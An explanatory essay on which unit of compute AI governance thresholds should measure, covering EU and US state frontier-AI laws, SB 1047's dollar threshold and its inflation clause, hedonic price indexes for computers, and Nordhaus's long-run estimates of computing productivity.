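# Which unit of compute should AI governance thresholds measure?

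## What a compute threshold is for and how to judge its unit

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which a law or company policy applies to an AI model, its developer or the machines that run it. Since 2023, governments have used such thresholds to identify the few general-purpose AI models that might cause large-scale harm and to place duties on the companies that build them. The usual unit is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26.

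Most public argument is about where to set the threshold, but the unit matters at least as much. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same number of operations costs less and produces a more capable model each year. Economists had a similar problem when they tried to track the price of computers whose quality kept changing. A legislator could instead count operations adjusted for better training methods, the money a system needs to finish a task, or the speed of the computing facility that does the work.

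### Operations and operations per second

These models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets those numbers. A language model starts with arbitrary values and predicts the next word of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough of these corrections, the model can write, translate and program. Developers call this long first run pre-training and follow it with further rounds, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computation.

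A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. Raw training FLOP is the total number of these operations used to train a model, with no adjustment for how well the developer used them. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the rate at which a chip or group of chips performs them. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is then the car's speed, and slower chips can reach the same total by running for longer.

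*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the weekly output of an Nvidia A100 chip as about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, based on its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that pace, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach the European threshold and ten years to reach the American one. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the rated speed.

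Careful writers still confuse total operations with operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, defines the FLOPs in these laws as operations "per second". The EU threshold would then require some 32 billion A100s working at once, and no model would ever cross it. A rate does make sense in a rule about machines. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both measures, requiring reports on computing clusters above a certain speed and on models trained with more than a certain total number of operations.

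### The lines now in law

That order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above it had to notify the federal government, describe how they secured the model and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the number remains in state law.

Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, unless the presumption is rebutted. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The provider also has ongoing duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* to evaluate the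 model, partly by having testers attack it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine which models count as general-purpose, and brings only paperwork on documentation, copyright and training content.

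AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirmed in October that three American states have enacted frontier laws. In almost the same words, all three define a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The European presumption mentions only floating-point operations. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two tiers of duty. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report when releasing it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow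 a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models.

New York's RAISE Act copies this structure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's law, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold and 72-hour deadline but has stricter inspection requirements than the other two laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027. From January 2028, they must also publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit by an independent third party.

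The EU and US state thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate the largest training runs go from the lower threshold to the higher one in only about 20 months.

### What a first filter does

A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP carries much the same risk as one trained with 0.9 × 10^25. A threshold between them determines whom the regulator examines, and the examination is supposed to determine the rest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an initial filter, a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and a risk threshold concerns how much expected harm society will accept. Of the three measures, training compute is the least directly related to harm. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error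 tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk, but each link is weaker than the one before.

Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates, capability tests and effective compute are all better proxies for risk than a raw compute count. They still favor the count because a filter has to work cheaply and before a model is trained, when nobody can test it. The expert group behind SB 53 came to a similar view. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group thought training compute might be the "most attractive option" and warned that scoping a law by properties of the developer, such as headcount, could miss key players.

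The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she mistakes the threshold's function, since a coarse filter is tolerable when a finer test follows. Whether that reply succeeds depends on the law. Models above the threshold do face a finer test. The state laws, for instance, require large developers to define their own capability thresholds. For models below it, the EU Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, but the states have no such remedy. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned of this problem, saying that smaller, specialised models might turn out as dangerous as the large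 ones the bill covered. The choice of unit therefore matters more in California, New York and Illinois than in the EU.

### Six tests for a unit

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it lists criteria for the department to weigh. Three of these criteria bear directly on the choice of unit.

One test of a unit is whether a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover it, so that it can prepare for its duties. Another is simplicity, since a rule that takes research to apply will produce disputes and delay. The third is whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. A count of operations can be verified this way because the company that rents out the chips knows roughly how much computation a customer used. Heim and Koessler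 point out that this company can confirm the amount without revealing how the customer's model works.

These tests concern administration, and a unit could be knowable, simple and verifiable but still useless. It also has to track capability, meaning that models above the line should generally be able to do more than models below it. Raw training FLOP does this fairly well among models of the same generation, though unevenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, capability does not necessarily rise smoothly with computation.

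The fifth test is resistance to evasion. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, which Arnold, Bullock and colleagues addressed to the California group, lists it alongside risk-tracking, clarity and flexibility. A unit fails this test if a developer can get below the threshold while keeping the same model, for example by moving work into a category the rule leaves out. Training less is not evasion in this sense, because the developer ends up with a weaker model.

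Last, a unit should keep its meaning as technology changes. As researchers publish better methods and manufacturers sell better chips, powerful models can fall below the threshold without any developer trying to evade it. Better drafting can often stop deliberate evasion by one developer, but no anti-avoidance clause can prevent this loss of meaning, which affects all developers at once.

A measure that does well on one test can do badly on another. A good capability examination would do best on the fourth test but fail the first, because its result is available only after training. Annual revenue is easy to check, but regulators can learn little from it about any particular model. SB 53 uses revenue as a second filter to spare small companies the heavier duties, and it is a sensible choice for that purpose.

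### The accounting behind the units

Two equations connect most of the candidate units:

training FLOP = dollars spent × operations per dollar

effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

Operations per dollar depend on the price and speed of chips and on how fully the developer uses them. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given number of operations. Researchers express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the operations needed for the same performance. If a reference method needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a given performance and a new method needs 10^25 FLOP, the gain is four, and the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

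The first equation applies to SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. These two thresholds coincide only when a dollar buys exactly 10^18 operations. Once a dollar buys twice as many, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million, so a model can exceed the compute threshold without reaching the cost threshold.

Each unit fixes a different part of this chain. A dollar threshold fixes spending while chips and methods improve. A FLOP threshold fixes the product of spending and chip performance, leaving only methods free to improve. An effective compute threshold tries to fix the product of all three. Cost per task and system-level throughput lie outside the chain, because the first measures the cost of using a system and the second measures how fast an installation can compute.

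### Capability at the threshold, and coverage

When people call a threshold out of date, they may mean that capability at the threshold has changed or that its coverage has. Capability at the threshold is what the best model trained with exactly that much compute can do at a given date. Coverage is the set of models or developers that the threshold applies to at that date. Either can change without the other, as a hypothetical industry of six developers shows. Each developer trains one model, and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

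| Case | Training runs, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Models above the line | Effective compute of a model exactly at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 60, 30, 12, 8, 4, 2 | 3 | 10^25 |
| Chips four times cheaper, same budgets | 240, 120, 48, 32, 16, 8 | 5 | 10^25 |
| Methods four times better, same runs | 60, 30, 12, 8, 4, 2 | 3 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Methods four times better, runs half as large | 30, 15, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 4 × 10^25 |

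When chips get cheaper, two more developers cross the threshold, but a model trained at the threshold is no more capable than before. When methods improve and training runs stay the same size, a model at the threshold becomes more capable, but the threshold still covers the same three companies. The fourth company, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, has no obligations, even though its model now has more effective compute than the second-largest model had in the starting year. In the last case, developers use half of the gain from better methods to reduce their training compute, so the threshold covers fewer of them even though every model has improved.

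Both movements are under way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for the three years after 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP using 2023 methods, which is above the threshold in Biden's order. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are estimates, and developers often keep their training totals private, so the real numbers may well be higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months.

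Rising capability at the threshold is a reason to lower it, while growing coverage is a reason to raise it. Which reason should take priority depends on what the law is for. SB 53 instructs its reviewers to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier of development, which favours raising the threshold as the leading models advance. But the harms the law names, such as expert help with a biological weapon, do not become less serious when a better model exists. The California legislature seems to have noticed this tension. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that additional legislation may then be needed.

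## Hedonic price indexes and the case of a dollar threshold

A fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more operations as computation gets cheaper. How many more depends on how far the price of computation has fallen, which is hard to measure because the computers on sale change from year to year. *Price Indexes for Microcomputers* (Berndt and Griliches, 1993) reports that the average price of a new personal computer in the United States fell only 3% between 1982 and 1988, from $3,618 to $3,508. Over the same six years, the average memory of a new model grew elevenfold, and its clock speed, the rate at which the processor takes its basic steps, more than tripled.

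The average price of a computer can rise while computing gets cheaper. According to sales figures in Gordon's *Computer Processors and Peripherals* (1990), the average price of a mainframe rose from $420,000 in 1955 to $968,000 in 1984. Yet Gordon's price index, which holds the quality of the machines constant, fell by a factor of more than 300 between 1954 and 1984.

Statisticians faced this problem in the national accounts. To find how much equipment businesses bought, they divide spending by a price index, a number that tracks a price relative to a base year. According to Gordon, US statisticians assumed until December 1985 that computer prices never changed. A company that spent the same sum on computers in 1965 and 1975 therefore appeared to have bought the same amount of computing in both years.

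### Following the same product

A matched-model index averages the price changes of products that are on sale unchanged in both periods. Its great advantage is that nobody has to define quality, because each product is compared only with itself. It also removes part of the error in a simple average of prices. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, in *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, found that the mean price of personal computers fell about 11% a year from 1989 to 1992, while a matched-model index fell about 20% a year.

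The index's weakness is that it leaves out new models in their first period, because they have no price from the year before. In effect, the statistician assumes that new models brought the same price change as the old ones. This causes little error where competition is quick. When a better machine arrives at the same price, the maker of the old one has to cut its price to keep selling it, and the index includes that cut.

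Gordon explains how this can fail for computers. Makers may discount their old models but keep reporting the list price, or they may leave the price unchanged and let sales decline. Either way, the old model's recorded price stays flat while buyers get more for their money. A model that leaves the market causes a similar error, because it drops out of the comparison just when its price would have fallen furthest.

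### Putting a price on performance

A hedonic index uses price differences between models on sale at the same time. Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, explained the idea with cars. An economist can compare the prices of large and small cars to estimate what buyers pay for extra horsepower, weight or length. With those estimates, the economist can work out what this year's car would have cost last year, even if nobody made it then.

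For computers with a single measure of performance, the simplest version is a regression, a statistical method that finds the line closest to a set of data:

ln(price) = a + b ln(performance) + year effect + error

Each model has one observation for every year it is on sale, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant a is the log price of a model with one unit of performance in the first year. The coefficient b measures how steeply price rises with performance. When b is 0.5, a model with 1% more performance costs about 0.5% more.

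The year effect is zero for every model in the first year and has the same value for every model in the second. It measures how far prices moved at any given level of performance. Raising e, about 2.718, to the power of the year effect turns it into a price ratio, so an effect of −0.22 means that prices fell by about 20%. The error term covers everything else that affects a model's price, such as its brand, its warranty or overpricing.

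The equation assumes that b stays the same in both years. That is a poor assumption over a long period, so economists often run a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years and chain the results together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* explains that pooling many years gives the largest sample, but the characteristics of computers change so quickly that machines from distant years are hard to compare.

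### A worked example

Suppose that a manufacturer brings out two new chips each year.

| Year | Chip | Performance | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 unit | $10,000 |
| 1 | B | 4 units | $20,000 |
| 2 | C | 4 units | $10,000 |
| 2 | D | 16 units | $20,000 |

In year 1, four times the performance costs twice as much. Since ln 2 is half of ln 4, b is 0.5, and the year 2 prices give the same figure. Chip C matches the performance of chip B at half the price, so the year effect is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and the constant-quality price has halved. Chip D, with 16 units of performance, costs $20,000, which is also half the $40,000 that year 1 prices imply for such a chip.

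Now suppose the manufacturer leaves chip B in its catalogue at $20,000. Chip B is the only chip with a price in both years, so a matched-model index uses only that chip and shows no change. If the manufacturer never changes the price of an existing chip, the index will stay flat even if the constant-quality price halves every year.

The same stale price can distort a hedonic index. If the economist adds chip B's year 2 listing to the regression as a fifth observation, the estimated fall shrinks from 50% to about 26%. The regression gives the listing the same weight as a real sale, even though hardly anyone would buy at that price.

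Dividing price by performance gives yet another answer, a fall of three quarters, from $10,000 per unit of performance for the cheaper chip in year 1 to $2,500 in year 2. Half of that ratio comes from the move to a larger chip, since larger chips were already cheaper per unit in year 1. Price divided by performance measures the constant-quality price only when b is 1, meaning that twice the performance costs twice as much.

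### From cars to personal computers

Griliches credited the method to A. T. Court, who had already proposed it for cars, and later wrote in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity* that there was "nothing particularly original" about his own first paper. That paper did show how much difference the method could make. The average list price of the cars in his sample rose from $2,113 in 1950 to $2,800 in 1960. When he valued the improvements at what buyers paid for them in 1950, better quality explained the whole increase. When he used 1960 values instead, it explained a little over half. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in which year's values they use. Griliches did not yet recommend that agencies make such adjustments routinely.

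Gregory Chow's *Technological Change and the Demand for Computers* applied the method to computers in 1967. Official statistics followed much later. In joint work between IBM and the US government, Rosanne Cole and colleagues built price indexes for processors and other computer equipment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (1986) published these indexes soon after adding a computer price index to the national accounts. Gordon reports that Cole and colleagues calculated matched-model and hedonic indexes for the same sample of computers and showed that the matched-model assumption about new models was wrong. The official index left out minicomputers and personal computers, even as mainframes' share of the value of computer purchases fell from 97% in 1969 to 46% in 1984.

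Berndt and Griliches filled part of that gap with 1,265 price observations on personal computers from 1982 to 1988. They controlled for memory, clock speed, disk storage, manufacturer and several other features, and calculated price indexes in nine ways. Depending on the method, prices fell by an average of about 20% to 34% a year relative to consumer prices. All nine indexes fell quickly, but the slowest and fastest rates produce very different total declines over six years.

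Cole, commenting on the study in the same volume, objected to clock speed as a measure of quality. By that measure, IBM's PS/2 Model 80 was a little over three times as fast as the older PC/XT. On benchmarks that ran spreadsheets, word processors and accounting programs, it was between six and nine times as fast. An economist who relies on clock speed therefore underestimates both the improvement in quality and the fall in quality-adjusted price. Cole was not convinced that hedonic methods work better than matched models for personal computers, provided that statisticians update their sample often enough. Berndt and Griliches wanted to repeat the work with direct measures of performance.

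### Intel's chips from 2000 to 2013

This happened again a generation later with microprocessors, the main chips in personal computers. The US producer price index, an official matched-model index of what producers charge, showed microprocessor prices barely falling after 2009, even though the chips were still getting much faster. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) investigated this puzzle in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*

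They found the explanation in Intel's published wholesale prices. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. New chips continued to improve, while the list prices of most older ones stayed the same, as with chip B.

For their hedonic index, Byrne and colleagues matched 177 of Intel's desktop chips to scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit organisation that times chips on standard tasks. They ran one regression for each pair of neighbouring years, using only prices from a chip's first four quarters on the market because list prices could become outdated after that. In the regression for 2010 and 2011, the year effect was −1.027, which means that prices at constant performance fell by about 64% in a year.

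| Average change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, benchmark scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, benchmark scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

All four methods agreed fairly well while Intel was still cutting the prices of its older chips, but they did not agree at all after 2009. A price that falls 6% a year is at 78% of its starting level after four years, while one that falls 42% a year is at 11%.

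The choice of chips does not explain the difference, because Byrne and colleagues found a fall of only 5% a year after 2009 when they applied the official matched-model method to their own sample. List prices also count against the official figure. The list price of newly introduced chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing at the end, and each year's chips were faster than the last. The constant-quality price must therefore have fallen faster than 11% a year, regardless of the regression used.

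The exact rate is less certain, because Intel does not publish what customers pay for each model. Intel may have given large buyers growing discounts on older chips, or fewer and fewer buyers may have paid the full list price. Byrne and colleagues argue that a regression on early prices works in both cases. The economist Kenneth Flamm doubted that there were hidden discounts, because he found that the relationship between Intel's list prices and retail prices did not change after 2006. Byrne and colleagues reply that retail prices are no guide to the terms a large computer maker gets, and they cite a report that Intel gave Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

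The bottom row of the table supports Cole's complaint about clock speed. For that row, Byrne and colleagues replaced the benchmark scores with seven technical features, including clock speed, memory on the chip and number of cores (processing units that work in parallel). Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips ran too hot, and Intel improved performance through extra cores and better designs instead. The hedonic regression held technical features constant rather than performance, so it missed most of these gains and found little improvement in quality and a much slower fall in price. A regulator who measured AI chips by a single rated speed could make the same mistake if designers started to improve the chips in other ways.

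### What the regression cannot tell

Even a regression with the right characteristics measures something narrower than quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), which finds the same sticky list prices in AI services, bases this limit on two works of economic theory. Sherwin Rosen showed in 1974 that a hedonic regression recovers the schedule of prices at which buyers and sellers trade goods of different quality. The slope of that schedule depends on both what buyers want and what sellers can make, so b measures neither the value of performance to a particular buyer nor the cost of producing it.

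Ariel Pakes showed in 2003 that a hedonic index gives an upper bound on the true change in the cost of living. The index tracks the cost of buying the same qualities as before. A buyer who can still afford those qualities may do better by choosing something else at the new prices, so the index can understate the buyer's gain. Pakes also warned against interpreting the individual coefficients as measures of tastes or costs, and against assuming they stay constant over time.

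The error can also be in the opposite direction. In *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, Feenstra and Knittel argue that conventional hedonic methods may overstate the fall in the price of personal computers, because the software people run changes over time and affects how efficiently a computer works.

Griliches had already noticed that the hedonic method estimates what the market would charge, not whether buyers are right to pay it, which is the limit that matters most for regulation. He imagined garments that sell for 5% more with one union label and 15% more with three. The method predicts that a garment with two labels will sell for about 10% more, even if laboratory tests find no difference between the garments. A regulator has the opposite problem, because knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous may add a great deal to an AI model's risk and almost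 nothing to its price. A hedonic index would therefore give that knowledge almost no weight.

### Converting operations into dollars

For raw computation the conversion is simpler than for chips. A developer that rents chips by the hour can perform twice as many operations by renting them for twice as long, at roughly twice the cost. In the terms of the regression, b is about 1, so the constant-quality price of an operation is just dollars divided by operations. The inverse figure is

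operations per dollar = rated FLOP/s × share of rated speed achieved × 3,600 ÷ rental price per hour

If a developer achieves 40% of the A100's rated 312 trillion operations per second and pays $1 an hour for the chip (the share and the price are assumptions), a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 operations, and a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million. At 80% of the rated speed, the same run costs half as much. An inefficient developer can therefore cross a dollar threshold with a run that a more efficient competitor completes for less than the limit, whereas a FLOP threshold treats the two runs alike.

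### The $100 million test in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which was vetoed, set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million for a newly trained model. For a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, it set them at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

Developers were to calculate the cost from the average market prices of cloud computing at the start of training. This was sensible, since a company that owns its chips could otherwise have charged itself a low internal price to stay under the limit. But the definition did not specify a chip, region or contract length, and relied on the developer's reasonable assessment. It was also vulnerable to the problem that Byrne and colleagues found in Intel's price lists. If cloud companies keep listing old chips at old prices, an average of listed prices will overstate the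 cost of computation for a developer that trains on new ones.

The bill also required its dollar amounts to be adjusted for inflation each year from 1 January 2026, using the California Consumer Price Index and rounding to the nearest $100. That index tracks the prices urban households pay.

To see what the clause would have done, suppose that operations per dollar grow 35% a year, consumer prices rise 3% a year, and $100 million buys 10^26 operations at the start. The 35% rate is an assumption, although William Nordhaus and other economists have measured the actual growth of computing over long periods.

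| Years elapsed | Operations that $100 million buys | Limit under the inflation clause | Operations that this limit buys | Limit that still buys 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 × 10^26 | $100.0 million | 1.00 × 10^26 | $100.0 million |
| 1 | 1.35 × 10^26 | $103.0 million | 1.39 × 10^26 | $74.1 million |
| 2 | 1.82 × 10^26 | $106.1 million | 1.93 × 10^26 | $54.9 million |
| 3 | 2.46 × 10^26 | $109.3 million | 2.69 × 10^26 | $40.6 million |

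After three years, $100 million buys about 2.5 times as many operations as before. To keep the amount of computation constant, the legislature would have to cut the limit to about $41 million. The inflation clause instead raises it to $109 million, because the clause adjusts for the price of household goods, which is rising, while the price of computation is falling.

The calculation also depends on whether the growth rate is adjusted for inflation. The example measures growth in current dollars, as the bill did, but many price series for computers, including those of Berndt and Griliches, are relative to consumer prices. An agency that confused the two kinds of rate would set the wrong limit even with perfect data. If the 35% in the example were relative to consumer prices, operations per current dollar would grow by only 31% a year, and the limit would have to fall to about $44 million.

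SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both limits, so the higher limit determined which models were covered. In the example, both limits start at 10^26 operations. After three years, a model needs 2.69 × 10^26 operations to exceed the dollar limit, so the limit in operations no longer affects which models are covered.

The state could not have corrected this without new legislation. The bill let California's Government Operations Agency change the operations threshold starting in 2027 but, as Inside Global Tech noted, not the dollar threshold. The agency could have narrowed the law by raising the operations threshold. If it had lowered that threshold to catch dangerous models that were cheap to train, every model below the dollar threshold would still have been exempt.

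There is a reasonable case for the clause if it was meant to protect small companies. Adjusting the limit for consumer prices exempts the same real budget over time, so a start-up that can afford $50 million of computation stays exempt even when that sum buys far more than it used to. A test of company revenue protects small companies more directly, without exempting a wealthy developer's cheap model.

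A legislature could instead tie the dollar limit to the price of computation. If the price index were perfect, the limit would always equal the cost of 10^26 operations, so it would be equivalent to a FLOP threshold. If the index were wrong, the limit would drift away from that cost. For example, if the true price fell 42% a year while the official index fell 6%, as happened with microprocessors after 2009, the limit would fall by only 22% in four years and would then buy about seven times as much computation as the legislature intended. Counting operations directly avoids this error.

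Any rule for updating a threshold holds something constant, whether or not its drafters chose it. The inflation clause holds constant the amount of household goods that the threshold sum could buy. But the danger from the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons mentioned in SB 1047's findings does not depend on consumer prices. Legislators have to state which quantity they want to hold constant, because an agency cannot infer it from the figure of $100 million.

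## Long-run studies of computing productivity

The SB 1047 example assumed that operations per dollar grow 35% a year. The actual rate has varied widely over time. Estimates of it also differ, because economists disagree about what to count as computing and what to compare its cost with. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) makes the longest comparison, using the performance and cost of 253 computing devices, from pencil and paper, abacuses and mechanical adding machines to the personal computers of 2006.

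### A unit for clerks and computers

Nordhaus built an index of computer power in which calculation by hand equals one. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. He would have preferred to list the tasks people use computers for, weight each by its economic importance and track the total cost, but almost no data exist on how the mix of tasks changed over time.

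Until the Second World War nearly all commercial machines did nothing but add, so Nordhaus could compare them by how long an addition took. To link them to later machines, he used a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which in outline is

computer power = information per operation ÷ average time per operation

The average time per operation assumes seven additions for every multiplication, and is about 16 seconds by hand. Information per operation rises with the length of the numbers and the size of the memory. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that also counted input and output time. For recent machines he used benchmark programs, including the tests that Byrne and colleagues later matched to Intel's chips. By 2000 those tests covered chess, word processing, image recognition and fluid dynamics.

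A unit of this index is therefore not a FLOP, although Nordhaus offers a rough conversion of 475 units to one FLOP. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, explains why he did not just count instructions per second. Such a count ignores the length of the numbers and the difficulty of each instruction, and he compared it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. A FLOP count also ignores the length of the numbers.

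An index that links several measures could accumulate large errors over a trillionfold change. To check, Nordhaus had an ordinary Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, which took 315 and 60 seconds respectively. The machine's performance was 4.7 × 10^11 times that of hand calculation by Moravec's formula and 4.1 × 10^11 times by the linked index. This agreement supports using the index for arithmetic, but it is little evidence of the index's accuracy for other computing tasks.

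The early data are much weaker. One source is a 1909 book in which Burroughs, a company that sold adding machines, reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with one of its machines. Another is a 1946 addition contest in Tokyo, which an abacus champion finished in 75 seconds and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in 120. Nordhaus warns that estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three.

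### Cost in dollars and in hours of work

To get from performance to cost, Nordhaus spread the price of each machine over its use:

cost per computation = yearly cost of the machine ÷ (computations per second × seconds of use per year)

The yearly cost of a computer includes 10% of the purchase price for interest, 10% for depreciation, and the cost of operating the machine. Before operating costs, a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or about $0.00003 per second over an assumed 2,000 hours of use. If it performs a million computations a second, that is also the cost of a million computations.

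He expressed the cost both in constant dollars, by dividing by a general price index, and in labour time, by dividing by the hourly wage. Labour time is how long someone has to work to pay for the computation. By hand, a million computations take 278 hours, which cost $458 in 2006 prices at the wages of the time.

| Standard | Improvement from hand calculation in 1850 to 2006 |
|---|---|
| Speed | 2.05 trillion times |
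| Computation per constant dollar | 7.1 trillion times |
| Computation per hour of labour | 73 trillion times |

Nordhaus's abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. The result therefore varies about 45-fold with the choice of standard, even for the same machines and the same unit of computing. The last two rows differ because the wages implied by his figures rose from about $1.65 an hour to about $17 in constant dollars, so an hour's pay buys ten times as much of everything, including computation.

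A factor of 45 is more than four times the factor separating the European and American thresholds, though it may look small beside a trillion and amounts to only eight or nine years of progress at the post-war pace.

### The break in the 1940s

For most of the period covered, computing improved slowly. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs followed, and the cost of computation began to fall sharply. Nordhaus's statistical test gives 1944 as the most likely date of this break in the trend, though it does not rule out the neighbouring years.

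Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, reported growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The 2002 version gave close to 50%, and the 2007 article gave 45% since 1945. The 2007 figure is a logarithmic rate, which compounds to 57% a year, the highest of the three. The pace also varied over time, with computation per constant dollar growing about 24% a year from 1975 to 1985 and more than doubling every year in the following decade.

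Levels are easier to get wrong than growth rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of a chart in the 2001 paper seems to be mislabelled by about seven orders of magnitude. Such a mistake multiplies every value by the same number, so it doesn't affect growth rates. But a threshold is a level, so one based on the mislabelled values would be wrong by the same factor.

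Nordhaus also found that official statistics recorded much slower price falls. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers and related equipment fell by roughly a fifth a year relative to general prices. By his own estimate, the price of computer power fell by about 40% a year over almost the same period. Compounded over 35 years, the official rate implies that computers became around a thousand times cheaper, while his implies that computation became about 50 million times cheaper.

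Nordhaus gives two reasons why the official price indexes for computers fell more slowly than his own measure. First, the official indexes valued a computer by its components, such as memory and disk size, and did not measure how fast it completed a task. A hedonic regression, which estimates prices from a product's features, can only be as good as the features it uses, as Byrne and colleagues also found with Intel's chips. Second, a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the Intel chip accounted for $218. Nordhaus calculates, though, that removing the other parts would speed up the measured fall by only about three percentage points a year, so most of the gap must come from elsewhere.

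Nordhaus's index also has weaknesses. The benchmark tests give equal weight to all their tasks, including some that hardly any household performs, such as simulating subatomic particles. Results also depend on the test used. Over 11 months in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar on the same 30 machines improved by 38% a year when measured with one suite of office programs and by 24% with another. Nordhaus thinks the index probably understates long-run improvement, because it doesn't count the benefit of being able to do tasks that earlier machines could not do at all.

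### The price of a lamp and the price of light

Nordhaus had already encountered the gap between components and performance in a 1990s study of lighting. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts that he burned 9 kg of wood while measuring the firelight with a light meter, then measured the light from a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil. He wanted to find the price of light itself, in lumen-hours. A lumen is a unit of brightness. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, and a typical modern bulb gives off almost a hundred times as many.

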